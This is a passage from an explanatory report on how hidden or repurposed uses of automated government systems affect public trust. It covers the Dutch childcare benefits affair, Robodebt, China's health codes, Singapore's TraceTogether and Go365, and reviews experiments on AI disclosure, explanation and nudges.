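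The 2020 inquiry concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. A second parliamentary inquiry, led by the Socialist politician Michiel van Nispen, reported in 2024. It found that cabinet and parliament had failed, that government services had acted illegally and that the legal system had fallen short. Several services had broken equal-treatment rules by registering nationality as a risk factor. The inquiry also blamed journalists and members of parliament for encouraging one another to demand tougher policies. It judged that the real fraud in the Bulgarian case had been far less clear-cut than reported in the headlines. It warned that the patterns behind the affair remained and that another scandal could happen at any time.

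### The algorithm, the law and the courts

A better risk model would have prevented only some of the harm. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, helps to explain why. It uses system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for accidents caused by the way parts of a system interact, even if each part seems to work. The researchers applied this approach to the Tax Authority's main processes and identified three problems.

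Several divisions could add and change warnings about people in the same central database, but they followed different standards. Caseworkers often could not tell who had entered a warning or acted on it, so the data became less reliable.

The risk models and a monitoring list of people under suspicion reinforced each other. Once someone was on the list, the models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the Tax Authority also used data from the list to train and test the models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

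A simplified example shows how such a loop can make one group look riskier than it is. Two groups of 1,000 families both make mistakes at a rate of 5%. Staff check 200 families from the first group and 40 from the second, so they find about ten mistakes in the first and two in the second. If developers train the next model on those findings without allowing for the number of checks, families in the first group will seem five times as risky, and the model will send more of them for checking. This resembles the laboratory setting in which researchers repeatedly retrain a system on results it helped produce. Enbergs and colleagues did not estimate how many false accusations the Dutch loop caused.

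The third problem was a box marked "1x1", which caseworkers used to indicate that a parent needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre believed it meant proven fraud, so they refused these parents a personal payment plan. Removing nationality from the risk score would not have corrected this human mistake.

Lawmakers and judges also contributed. The Council of State advises the Dutch government on proposed laws, and one of its divisions is the country's highest administrative court. The Council had warned that the law needed a hardship clause, which would let officials depart from a rule when the result was grossly unfair, but the government left the clause out and parliament passed the law anyway. The Council's court continued to approve the all-or-nothing approach even after its consequences were known. The Council apologised to parents in 2021.

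| Part of the system | Main contribution to the harm | What would probably have remained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Unequal selection of people for investigation | Ruinous debts for parents whom staff selected in other ways |
| Recovery rule without a hardship clause | Small mistakes turned into very large debts | Discrimination in who faced investigation |
| Shared lists and labels | Suspicion that lasted for years, and refused payment plans | Large debts, though more parents could have repaid gradually |
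| Courts and parliament | Late correction | The first wrongful decisions, but probably far fewer later ones |

The term "algorithm scandal" understates how much the law mattered. Choosing whom to investigate by a fair lottery would have ended the discrimination in selection, but a selected parent could still have had to repay everything because of a missing receipt.

### What the inquiries can establish about trust

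The Australian Commission found that Robodebt had "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system" (quoted in Flew, *The other cost of Robodebt*). Van Nispen's committee wrote that "a government that does not see people loses trust".

Inquiries are much better suited to establishing who knew what, and when. The Robodebt Royal Commission obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. It relied heavily on emails and briefs because it had little direct evidence. Successive drafts showed when the word "averaging" was dropped, and emails showed which officials had already seen the legal objections. This allowed the Commission to distinguish people who meant to mislead from people who may have misunderstood the law.

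The Commission received 1,099 submissions, and victims described their fear when notices arrived and debt collectors contacted them. This is strong evidence that the scheme damaged some people's trust. But the submissions cannot show how opinion changed across the country, because people who were badly harmed, or who work with those who were, have more reason to write to an inquiry than people who barely noticed the scheme. Measuring that change would require repeated surveys from before and after the scandals.

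Flew, who researches trust and the media, goes further than the Commission. He writes that Robodebt damaged trust in government, artificial intelligence (AI) and the media, particularly among the people who depend most on welfare. This is plausible for people who received false debts, but he offers no survey data. The claim about AI also needs care, since Robodebt did not use AI in the sense of a system that learns. People might still blame AI for it because the name suggests a robot.

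### Braithwaite's argument about cooperation

Valerie Braithwaite, who studies how people respond to regulation, argued in 2020 that the damage could spread well beyond welfare. Governments often use "integrity" to mean that claimants do not cheat the system, but she used it to mean that the government's own actions should be consistent, serve a sound purpose by proper means, and respond to people's needs.

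Braithwaite argued that people who feel unjustly treated by one part of government become wary of other parts too. They pay less attention to official messages, keep their distance, and may stop cooperating on unrelated matters such as tax. Someone who needs benefits cannot easily leave the welfare system, but can try to stay out of the tax records that led to the false debt by doing undeclared work for cash. She feared that honest people would then work alongside experienced tax evaders and organised criminals, and that the lost tax could offset much of the money Robodebt was supposed to save.

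To support her argument, Braithwaite cited a 2004 study which found that tax evasion increased when the Australian tax system took on unpopular tasks such as collecting child support and student loans. She also cited a 2005 survey in which 86% of Australians said it was very important or essential for a trustworthy government to treat people with respect, and 79% said the same about being accountable for its actions. She thought that people might forgive incompetence, which they had come to expect from large organisations, more readily than a refusal to admit and correct mistakes. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the calculation error would damage the government's reputation for ability, and years of denial would damage its reputation for integrity.

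None of this research measured what people did after Robodebt. The 2005 survey shows which qualities people wanted from government, but not whether they cooperated less when it lacked them. Braithwaite also acknowledged that most people cooperate for practical reasons even when they doubt a government's credibility, and that they seemed to be doing so in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. She estimated from earlier work that 10% to 20% of the population would disengage or play games with the authorities.

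People could move into cash work without losing trust in the government. The hotel worker with the false $4,550 debt could avoid another one by taking her next busy season's wages in cash, whatever she thought of the government. If many people did this, tax records would become a less accurate guide to earnings because the department had used them to find debts, as Goodhart's law predicts. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the later tax returns of people who received false debts with those of people who had equally irregular earnings but received no false debts. Surveying both groups would help show whether any fall in declared income came from distrust or from caution about the next automated check.

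## Health data and scores turned to undisclosed uses

In Robodebt, officials used tax records to raise welfare debts. Officials have also used health data for purposes unrelated to health, and two such cases came to light in China and Singapore during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a West Virginia dispute, by contrast, people resented a health programme even though the insurer had announced it openly.

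### How China's health codes worked

From February 2020, local governments in China worked with technology companies to give residents a coloured health code on their phones. Shen and Wang (2023), in *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics*, explain that people gave their identity number, travel history and symptoms when they registered. The local system combined these answers with other data, including the phone's location, and assigned a colour. Green let people move freely, yellow kept them out of public places, and red meant 14 days of quarantine. Shops, stations and parks checked the codes at the door. *COVID-19 and Health Code* reports at least 900 million users.

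The code's colour was a proxy for the risk that someone would spread the virus, and it depended heavily on where the person's phone had been. *Living in the era of codes* (Yu, 2022) retells a story from Chinese social media about a flight to Tibet that had to divert to Chengdu, then a high-risk area. The stop would have turned every passenger's code yellow, so the captain suggested that they keep their phones off. They did, and their codes stayed green. The story may not be true, but the system did have this weakness, because switching off a phone doesn't change its owner's exposure.

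*Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) classes the health code as an AI application and objects that the public could not inspect its algorithm, which also makes it unclear how much the systems relied on machine learning rather than fixed rules. There was no single national system. According to Pekingnology's *State media leading backlash against local abuse of China's health codes*, cities seem to have run their own, and a local official with someone's identity or phone number may have been able to change the colour of that person's code.

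### Red codes for bank depositors in Henan

In April 2022, four rural banks in the central province of Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their money, amid a suspected fraud. Depositors from across China travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest and demand their savings. In June, many scanned a code at a station or hotel and saw their health codes turn red.

Sixth Tone (2022), a Shanghai-based news site, reported that a district epidemic office at first said this happened only to people who had not reported their arrival three days in advance. But depositors found that other travellers who made the same trip without an account at the banks kept their green codes. Some depositors got red codes without leaving home, after scanning a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them. Depositors complained online and to journalists, and within days the story was national news.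 One woman in Zhengzhou told Sixth Tone that her code and those of four relatives turned green again on the day the press began covering the story.

The city's disciplinary inspectors then investigated and found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes, 446 of them after arriving in Henan and 871 while elsewhere, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Feng Xianbin, who ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre, had decided with his deputy to assign the codes. Two other officials and a manager at a city data company had carried out the decision. Feng lost his posts, the deputy received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received formal demerits. Zhang reported in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that the codes were meant to prevent the depositors from protesting.

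Officials therefore chose the targets, and no algorithm had judged the depositors to be a risk. Automation made the decision effective because staff at every checkpoint would turn away anyone whose code scanned red, without knowing the reason for it. In Phoenix, schedulers entered false dates to improve a hospital's figures. The Zhengzhou officials also knowingly entered false information, but they did it to confine people, and it made no health measure look better.

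The evidence of concealment is strong, since the city's own inspectors confirmed that the red codes were unrelated to the epidemic. Their account is less reliable on who else was involved. They found that Feng and his deputy had acted without authorisation, a finding that protected everyone above them. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* points out that they also did not explain how the officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers. In July, some depositors' codes turned red again, and Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* could not identify a cause. The central government later issued nine prohibitions on misuse of the codes, but according to *A study of Chinese law on restricting personal liberty*, these remained guidance rather than law.

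### Police access to TraceTogether

Singapore introduced its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. The app, and later a small token for people without smartphones, recorded which other users had been nearby, so that health officials could find the contacts of anyone who fell ill. In June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of digital government, assured the public that the government would use the data only for contact tracing. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* suggests that this assurance may have encouraged people to join. In November, ministers made the next stage of reopening depend on a sign-up rate of 70%. The rate rose from around 50% in early December to 70% on 21 December, according to a speech by the opposition leader, Pritam Singh.

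Two weeks later, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use the data. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) replied that the Criminal Procedure Code allowed the police to obtain any data for an investigation, including TraceTogether's. Ministers told parliament the next day that the police had obtained TraceTogether data once, in a murder case (Malay Mail, 2021).

The power to obtain the data came from a general law, so the assurance was false without anyone changing the app or making a new decision. Balakrishnan said he had forgotten about the Code when he gave the assurance. In a speech to parliament, the opposition Workers' Party (2021) asked why nobody else in government had corrected him and other ministers for months. If his account is accurate, he made a mistake and concealed nothing, but it does not explain why his colleagues failed to correct him.

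The government admitted its error on 8 January and promised legislation. The law that followed in February limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence. Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the mistake but argued that it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). Even with its limits, the law expressly allowed a use that the original promise had ruled out.

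There is no clear sign that people stopped using TraceTogether. Participation was 78% on 5 January, according to Mothership (2021), and registration later reached nearly 100%. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore* attributes the later figure mainly to rules that required people to check in with TraceTogether before entering public places. Unlike patients in England, who can opt out of some sharing of their health records, Singaporeans could hardly refuse without losing access to those places. They could still register and then leave the token at home, which the registration figures would not show. The same study found only moderate compliance with requests that infected people upload their data, but it has no comparable figure from before the disclosure.

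The survey evidence is also inconclusive. *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* surveyed people at two hospital clinics from July 2020 to February 2021, a period that included the disclosure. But it did not follow the same people over time, and the government was handing out tokens and promoting the app during those months. In interviews for *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, a 24-year-old woman who distrusted the government brought up the police controversy, while a 50-year-old woman who had doubts about the app downloaded it because she trusted the government. Neither interview can establish whether the disclosure changed the woman's trust or confirmed what she already thought.

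### A wellness programme announced in advance

The Public Employees Insurance Agency (PEIA) covers teachers and other state employees in West Virginia. From 2014, its Healthy Tomorrows programme gave members a task each year. According to PEIA's *Benefit Coordinator Quarterly Workshop* (2018), the first task concerned having a regular doctor, and later ones required members to submit health measurements. Members who did not comply had $500 added to their deductible, the amount they pay for care before the insurance contributes.

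At the start of 2018, PEIA added Go365, a programme run by the private insurer Humana. It asked members about their weight, eating habits, stress and blood pressure, and gave points for each answer, West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported. From July, members with too few points would pay an extra $25 a month in premiums on top of the $500. A fixed rule can award points this way without AI. The points are also a weak proxy for health, because a member could earn them by reporting high blood pressure without doing anything to lower it.

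The money mattered to teachers, whose average salary was $44,700, according to the state encyclopedia e-WV. The pay rise on offer in January was 1%, or $447. A teacher who stayed out of Go365 would have lost $300 of that rise in premiums and could have paid up to $500 more in medical bills. Hunt (2018) reported that state lawmakers also worried the programme would punish employees who could not afford some of the technology.

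PEIA had not hidden the programme or the penalty. The teachers' union AFT-West Virginia told members that PEIA would not receive the data, but many people still called Go365 an invasion of privacy. On 29 January, Governor Jim Justice announced that Go365 would become voluntary, with no penalty. He said that PEIA could drop the $25 charge with minimal financial impact (West Virginia Governor's Office, *Gov. Justice recommends changes to PEIA's Go365*, 2018). The older programme continued, and for the 2020 plan year PEIA added $500 to the deductible of members whose results fell outside set ranges, unless a doctor certified that they could not meet them.

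Go365 was one of several grievances behind the strike that closed every public school in the state from 22 February. On 30 January, the Register-Herald's *Raleigh County teachers share concerns, say they're ready to take action* (2018) listed it alongside rising premiums, the 1% pay offer and a plan to abolish seniority. The penalty had been gone for more than three weeks when teachers walked out, and their main demands were better pay and lasting funds for their insurance. The strike ended on 6 March with a 5% pay rise, a freeze on premiums until July 2019 and a task force on the insurer, according to White's *West Virginia Legislative Brief* (2018). The programme probably helped to turn teachers against PEIA, but withdrawing it did not prevent the strike. The episode also shows that people can resent being measured even when they know exactly what the measurement is for, so anger after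 a hidden use is exposed is not always about the secrecy.

### Misuse compared with proxy drift

Deliberate misuse breaks a promise about what a measure is for, but proxy drift can happen without anyone breaking a promise. Even if no official in Zhengzhou had ever changed a code by hand, the colours could still have become a worse guide to infection as more travellers learned to switch off their phones. A more accurate forecast of infection would not have helped the depositors, because the officials ignored the forecast.

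An auditor would need different evidence for misuse and for drift. Misuse can leave a trace in the system's records, such as 1,317 changes of colour with no infection or contact to explain them. With drift, every entry may be correct, so the auditor has to measure separately whether the system still meets its goal. If random tests found the virus in 10% of people with red codes and 1% of those with green codes in March, but in 5% and 4% by June, the codes would have lost most of their value without anyone breaking a rule.

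Errors and deliberate misuse also need different remedies. Dismissing Feng may have deterred other officials, but it could not make the colours more accurate, and better data would not stop an official from overruling the system. Shen and Wang recommend published rules for changing a code and a way for people to appeal. An appeal would help in both situations, because people can challenge a wrong code without knowing whether it came from an error or an order.

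Misuse can also lead to drift, just as false debts could drive workers out of the tax records. People who fear that a health system will report them to the police may leave their phones at home. In a post about Henan that Pekingnology translated, Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-owned Global Times, similarly warned that using the health codes for other purposes would damage their authority and weaken public support for epidemic control.

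Singapore fits neither description well. The police used a lawful power, and according to Balakrishnan, the government broke its promise through forgetfulness. Users had still handed over their data with a false understanding of how it could be used. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, they might doubt the government's ability to check its own laws or, if they did not believe Balakrishnan, its integrity.

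### Why these cases cannot settle the effect on trust

There is little evidence on whether Hu's warning came true. Yu cites a survey in which trust in China's national government rose from 95% in 2018 to 98% in 2020, but that was two years before the red codes. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Evaluation of Digital Governance Technologies by Social Media Users*, analysed posts and comments about health codes on the social network Weibo from 2020 to 2022. Average sentiment, on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), ranged from 0.48 for the public's posts to 0.62 for the comments beneath them. They did not analyse reactions to Henan separately, so a burst of anger in June 2022 might not show in the three-year averages. They also collected the posts about six months after the incident, by which time users or censors could have deleted the angriest ones.

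Better data on Zhengzhou would still cover only one city, where depositors had also lost access to their savings. A depositor's anger at the local government could have come from the red code, the frozen account or both. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because newspapers seldom cover a hidden use that people discover and don't mind. A list of scandals will therefore exaggerate how often exposure damages trust.

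Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing who learns about an aim. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, did this in two online experiments in China, each with more than 1,000 people. Everyone read about the benefits of digital surveillance, and some also read that the state used it to monitor citizens or repress dissidents. Those who read about these uses supported surveillance less, especially the monitoring of smartphones. The difference can be attributed to what they read, but it is a difference in support for particular technologies, and people can withdraw that support while still trusting the government that uses them.

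## Experiments on how people react when they learn of automation or steering

Besides Chen and Zhan's work on state surveillance, randomised experiments have tested how people react to AI in public services and to nudges. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people towards one option without removing the others or changing their price.

These experiments use three treatments: disclosure, explanation and exposure. For example, a hospital might rank patients by predicted cost. Disclosure would mean the hospital itself tells patients about the ranking. Explanation would mean it gives a patient reasons for her own result, such as the facts that lowered her score. Exposure would mean a newspaper or another outsider reveals the ranking when the hospital had not mentioned it.

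### AI in British tax, welfare and bail decisions

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested reactions to AI among 1,198 people in the UK. They used a vignette experiment, in which people read randomly assigned descriptions of a situation and then answer the same questions. Each person read about tax returns, welfare applications and risk assessments for bail. For each subject, the researchers randomly chose one of five descriptions. The first described officials doing most of the work by hand, and the second described AI doing it faster and more cheaply. The other three repeated the benefits of AI and added a drawback. In the tax version, these were:

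- Dependency: the tax office had laid off so many specialists that it could neither find the cause of the AI's errors nor return to human checks.
- Lack of challenge: officials approved most of the AI's decisions without reviewing them, and the AI also handled the first round of objections. Only an expensive lawsuit guaranteed a human review.
- Opacity: nobody could find out which criteria the AI used, because its manufacturer refused to reveal them. Critics warned that it might favour wealthy taxpayers.

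| Description | Trust in government | Perceived loss of control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | about 4.5 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and lack of challenge | below 3.21 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and opacity | below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Even a favourable description of AI made people feel less in control, although it raised their trust. Reading about drawbacks increased the sense of lost control about three and a half times as much and lowered trust below the level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

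The trust score combined agreement with two statements, that the government always acts in citizens' best interests and that it makes quick and good decisions. The first is about the government's intentions, and the second is mostly about its ability. People who had just read about faster tax refunds might agree more with the second statement, which would raise the combined score even if they thought no better of the government's motives.

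The experiment also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of good or bad service. The description of human officials stressed delays and mistakes, so the gain in trust may have come from the promise of speed. The three drawbacks included concrete harms, such as lay-offs, uncorrected errors and nearly useless appeals. People would probably also lose trust in a tax office whose human staff approved decisions without reading them and refused to explain them, but no group read about such an office.

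Wuttke and colleagues use principal-agent theory to predict "failure by success", in which AI first gains support through efficiency and then loses it as people learn what they have given up. Their results are consistent with this, but they compared responses to different descriptions in a survey that took a median of 6.5 minutes and did not track opinions as a real system spread. Participants also had to imagine that their country worked as described before answering questions about "this country", so some may have been judging an imaginary government.

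The opacity description comes closest to a hidden aim, but its readers knew that the manufacturer was withholding something, unlike patients who do not know that a score exists. The experiment suggests how people might react once they learn that nobody will tell them the criteria, but it does not test how they would react to the criteria themselves.

### When one algorithm's failure counts against another

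An error by one agency's software may also affect how people expect other agencies' software to perform. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this with news stories about real failures. The first story, about the Arkansas home-care cuts, described a woman with cerebral palsy whose weekly help had fallen from 56 hours to 32. Half of the 205 participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and the other half that a person had.

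They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was also about half a point in a sample of 300 people matched to the US population and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to a belief that algorithms are much alike. In a further experiment with 502 people, everyone first read that 35% to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate, so both groups started from the same point. The gap was 0.67 points. Participants also rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than people (4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for 0.48 points of the gap. Their scores on a 16-question test about AI made no difference to the gap. In another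 experiment, the gap disappeared when the researchers told people that the algorithms had little in common.

Such generalisation is sometimes justified, although Longoni and colleagues argue that government systems are unlikely to resemble one another, because agencies commission them from various suppliers or build their own. But many American hospitals used the same cost-based score. Copies of a program repeat the same error and have much more in common than two officials who do the same job, so a patient who learned that the score had failed in one hospital would be right to suspect it in another.

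The generalisation is a mistake when the second system is different. An agency with a sound algorithm could then lose credibility because of another agency's bad one, and Longoni and colleagues warn that people might become less willing to apply for public services. However, the gap of about half a point is moderate, the ratings measure expected errors rather than trust in government, and the stories described open failures, not hidden aims.

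### Admitting to AI and getting caught

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments on how people react when a person or firm discloses using generative AI. More than 5,000 participants judged supervisors, professors, analysts, artists, investment funds and others, and consistently trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading. Trust fell by 18% for firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% for graphic designers who disclosed it.

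Trust fell even when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the AI's work or that AI had only done the proofreading, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People with favourable attitudes to technology reacted less strongly, but they still trusted AI users less. Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to people seeing the use of AI as less legitimate, meaning less proper for someone in that role.

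Exposure by a third party reduced trust more than disclosure did. People who hear nothing about AI may assume that the professor graded the essays alone, so the main result, which compares disclosure with silence, measures how learning about the AI affects trust. Comparing disclosure with exposure is closer to a test of honesty, because people learn about the AI in both cases.

A hospital that cared only about its trust score could have reason to hide its ranking. Suppose that disclosing the ranking would lower the score by 16 points, and being exposed for hiding it would lower the score by 24. If the chance of exposure is p, hiding the ranking lowers the score by 24p points on average. The hospital would therefore score higher on average by hiding the ranking whenever p is below two thirds, although its patients would be trusting it on a false premise.

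The 16 comes from the professor's percentage loss and the 24 is invented, so the example cannot be used to predict what a real hospital would lose. Most of the experiments were about individuals, and some were about firms. People may suspect that a professor who grades with AI is avoiding work, and may be less likely to suspect this of a tax office that speeds up refunds. That could help explain why the favourable description of government AI raised trust in the British experiment, though its readers had also learned about specific benefits, and neither team tested this explanation.

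The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* acknowledges that the trust penalty might fade as AI becomes more common and more reliable. The study is also limited as evidence about public agencies, because participants learned only that someone had used AI as a tool, not that the AI was pursuing an aim that conflicted with their interests.

### What explanations do to trust

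In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen tested two kinds of openness about automated decisions. Accessibility means that outsiders can inspect the algorithm, and explainability means that people can understand the reasons for a decision. The scenarios were a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and suspected welfare fraud, where they have more.

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* found that explanations made automated decisions seem more trustworthy, while accessibility mattered less. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* and confirmed the benefit of explanations, but found that accessibility also helped. FORRT's online atlas of replications therefore lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

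In a later study with a more realistic task, *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, including Grimmelikhuijsen, built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give people recommendations. In a representative survey of 717 people, some received an account of the procedure, some the reasons for the recommendation, and some both. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second survey, of 1,005 people, tested the effect of telling people how to get the outcome they wanted.

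Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may value the effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an explanation could raise trust in an agency with a sound system but also, more worryingly, in one with a hidden aim. For example, the hospital with the cost-based score could truthfully tell a patient that her result depended on her diagnoses, medicines and earlier treatment. She might then trust the ranking more without knowing that it predicted the cost of her care instead of her need for it.

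An explanation can therefore raise trust without making that trust better justified. To test whether it also helps people judge the system, researchers could show some participants a sound ranking and others a flawed one, and explain both equally well. A useful explanation would raise trust in the sound ranking and lower it in the flawed one. If trust rose equally in both, the explanation would only be reassuring people.

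### Telling people about a nudge

Governments have long used nudges to change numbers such as vaccination rates. A common nudge is a default, an option that takes effect unless people reject it, such as a pre-ticked box on a form. People may not notice the tick or know why it is there. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that such methods "work best in the dark". If he was right, a health ministry would have to choose between openness and effectiveness.

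*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants, that compared a nudge on its own with the same nudge plus a message about it. People were slightly more likely to go along with the nudge when they read the message, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, if half of people accepted a covert default, about 55% would accept a disclosed one.

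That small gain may not be real. Two methods of correcting for unpublished results reduced it to about zero, although a third increased it. The gain also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group without any nudge. Some messages asked people to help the researchers, which could have increased cooperation for reasons unrelated to openness. The safer conclusion is that advance disclosure usually did little to weaken the nudge's effect on choices.

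Disclosure had no clear effect on people's perceptions either. Nine of the effects concerned views of whoever was responsible for the nudge, which is the closest measure to trust. Their average was slightly positive but could have been due to chance. Bruns and colleagues also caution that 103 of the 117 effects came from defaults and that only two experiments took place in the field. Most choices were hypothetical or involved small stakes.

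Many participants may not have understood the message. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed several studies in which around half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In one pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed a default even when nobody pointed it out, and almost 60% did when a message mentioned it.

An experiment can understate a real effect on trust if some of the covert group notice the default and some of the disclosed group do not. Suppose that learning about a default reduces a person's trust by 10 points. If 33% of the covert group and 60% of the disclosed group notice it, average trust will differ between the groups by only 0.27 × 10, or 2.7 points. A small experiment could easily miss that difference, and its result would look like evidence that people do not mind.

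Michaelsen's findings on timing are more relevant to hidden aims. In the studies he reviewed, telling people about a nudge in advance did not damage the reputation of those responsible. In two experiments where people learned about it afterwards, they thought less of those responsible.

### Learning about the nudge after choosing

An online experiment in Japan, published in 2026, studied how people respond when they learn of steering in health policy only after they have chosen. In March 2024, 2,791 adults made a choice about a healthy meal, organ donation, a COVID-19 vaccine or a flu vaccine. Some saw two options with neither ticked, and the rest saw the option that the policy favoured already ticked. After choosing, the second group read that ticking an option in advance leads many people to accept it, and then they chose again.

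| Hypothetical choice | Accepted without a ticked box | Accepted with a ticked box | Accepted after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy meal | 44% | 58% | 42% |
| Organ donation | 52% | 55% | 45% |
| COVID-19 vaccine | 66% | 77% | 63% |
| Flu vaccine | 69% | 77% | 66% |

Of the people who had accepted the ticked option, 21% rejected it after the disclosure. In all four cases, final acceptance was slightly lower than among people who had never seen a ticked box. The groups that saw no ticked box had at most 90 people each, so these small differences could be due to chance. The researchers also did not ask anyone to choose a second time without the disclosure, so some people may have changed their answer just because they had another chance to think about it.

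The comparison between disclosures is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. A neutral version described only the effect of the ticked box. Another added that the government had wanted more people to accept, for the public good. A third attributed the nudge to a private group acting in its own interest, such as restaurants or drug companies.

For the flu vaccine, 7% of those who had accepted it changed their minds after the neutral version, 15% after the one about the government and 20% after the one about drug companies. For the COVID-19 vaccine, the figures were 12%, 26% and 19% respectively, although the increase for drug companies could have been due to chance. The choice of version made no clear difference for meals or organ donation. Naming the government could therefore weaken a nudge even when its stated purpose was to benefit the public.

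This result need not contradict the meta-analysis, because most of the earlier experiments told people about the nudge as they made their choice, and many gave less detail about who was behind it. The Japanese researchers also suggest that distrust of experts after the pandemic, or cultural differences, may have contributed, but they did not test either explanation with a sample from another country.

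The Japanese experiment measured choices and did not test whether the disclosure changed people's trust. Someone can reject a vaccine option because the disclosure made them reconsider it and still think well of the ministry, or might keep the option because they want the vaccine while resenting the way the ministry asked. The choices were also hypothetical.

### Why the findings can agree

Some of these experiments found that openness reduced trust and others found that it raised trust. They can all be right, because each compares people who know something with a different group. An invented set of trust scores for the hospital shows how:

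| What patients know about the ranking | Average trust (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| The hospital told them about it | 50 |
| The hospital told them about it and explained their own result | 55 |
| A newspaper revealed it after the hospital had kept quiet | 40 |

Suppose patients' trust in a hospital is 60 when they don't know about its use of automation or steering, 50 when the hospital discloses it, 55 when the hospital also explains it well, and 40 when someone else exposes it. An experiment on disclosure would find a 10-point loss of trust, while an experiment on explanation would find a 5-point gain. An experiment comparing exposure with disclosure would find a further 10-point loss. Hospital staff who read only the research on explanation might expect openness to raise trust above 60, but even a good explanation leaves it at 55.

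The scores would also depend on what people learned. Patients might trust the hospital more after hearing that its ranking found neglected illnesses, just as the British participants responded well to faster services. Hearing that the same ranking favoured expensive patients could reduce their trust, however tactfully the hospital announced it. Most experiments vary either what people learn or how they learn it, so they can't show whether exposure does more damage when the aim is worse.

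### The test nobody has run

None of these experiments directly tests how revealing a concealed health objective affects trust in a public institution. The British experiment measured trust in government but did not reveal a hidden aim. Schilke and Reimann tested the exposure of AI use, but mostly by individuals and firms that had used it for ordinary work. The Japanese experiment involved health policy and late disclosure, but it used a ticked box rather than an AI system, and many people would support the government's aim.

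The Japanese researchers left out two combinations that they thought participants might find unnatural. One was a private group acting for the public good, and the other was a public body pursuing its own interest, which is the combination closest to the cost-based score. Their results therefore cannot separate reactions to the government from reactions to benevolent aims. A health service that secretly ranked patients to save money would differ from both of the nudgers they described.

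In a more direct experiment, researchers could tell participants about a regional health service that uses AI to choose patients for extra nursing. Some participants would learn that it selects people by need, and others that it selects those whose care is likely to cost the most. Within each group, some would hear this from the service at the start, some from the service later, and others from a newspaper after the service had kept quiet. Researchers could measure trust in the service, its doctors and the national government before and after participants learn how patients are chosen, and again several months later.

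Comparing the two aims would show how much the content mattered, and comparing the service's late admission with the newspaper story would show the effect of exposure. The repeated questions would show whether the reaction lasted and spread to other institutions. But participants would be judging an invented service. A patient whose nursing depended on the score might react much more strongly, or say nothing because she still needed the hospital.

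## Trust measured in surveys and behaviour after real cases

The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a good case for checking whether trust falls in practice, outside an experiment, because researchers had been surveying the public and benefit recipients for years before it became a national scandal. The main political events were close together, with a damning parliamentary report in December 2020 and the government's resignation on 15 January 2021.

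### Dutch trust before and after the affair

About six weeks after the resignation, the polling firm I&O Research surveyed 1,448 Dutch adults. Kanne and Driessen (2021) report in *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* that 97% had heard of the affair and 71% said it had lowered their trust in government. Yet trust in members of parliament had risen from 43% in February 2018 to 49%, and trust in ministers had risen from 45% to 49%.

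Both results can be right. People who already distrusted the government could say the affair had lowered their trust further without changing the share who trusted it. Something else could also have raised trust by more than the affair reduced it. For example, if the pandemic had added 15 points since 2018 and the affair had taken away 9, the survey would have shown a rise of 6.

The pandemic did coincide with a large rise. Quarterly figures from Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* show when trust rose and fell:

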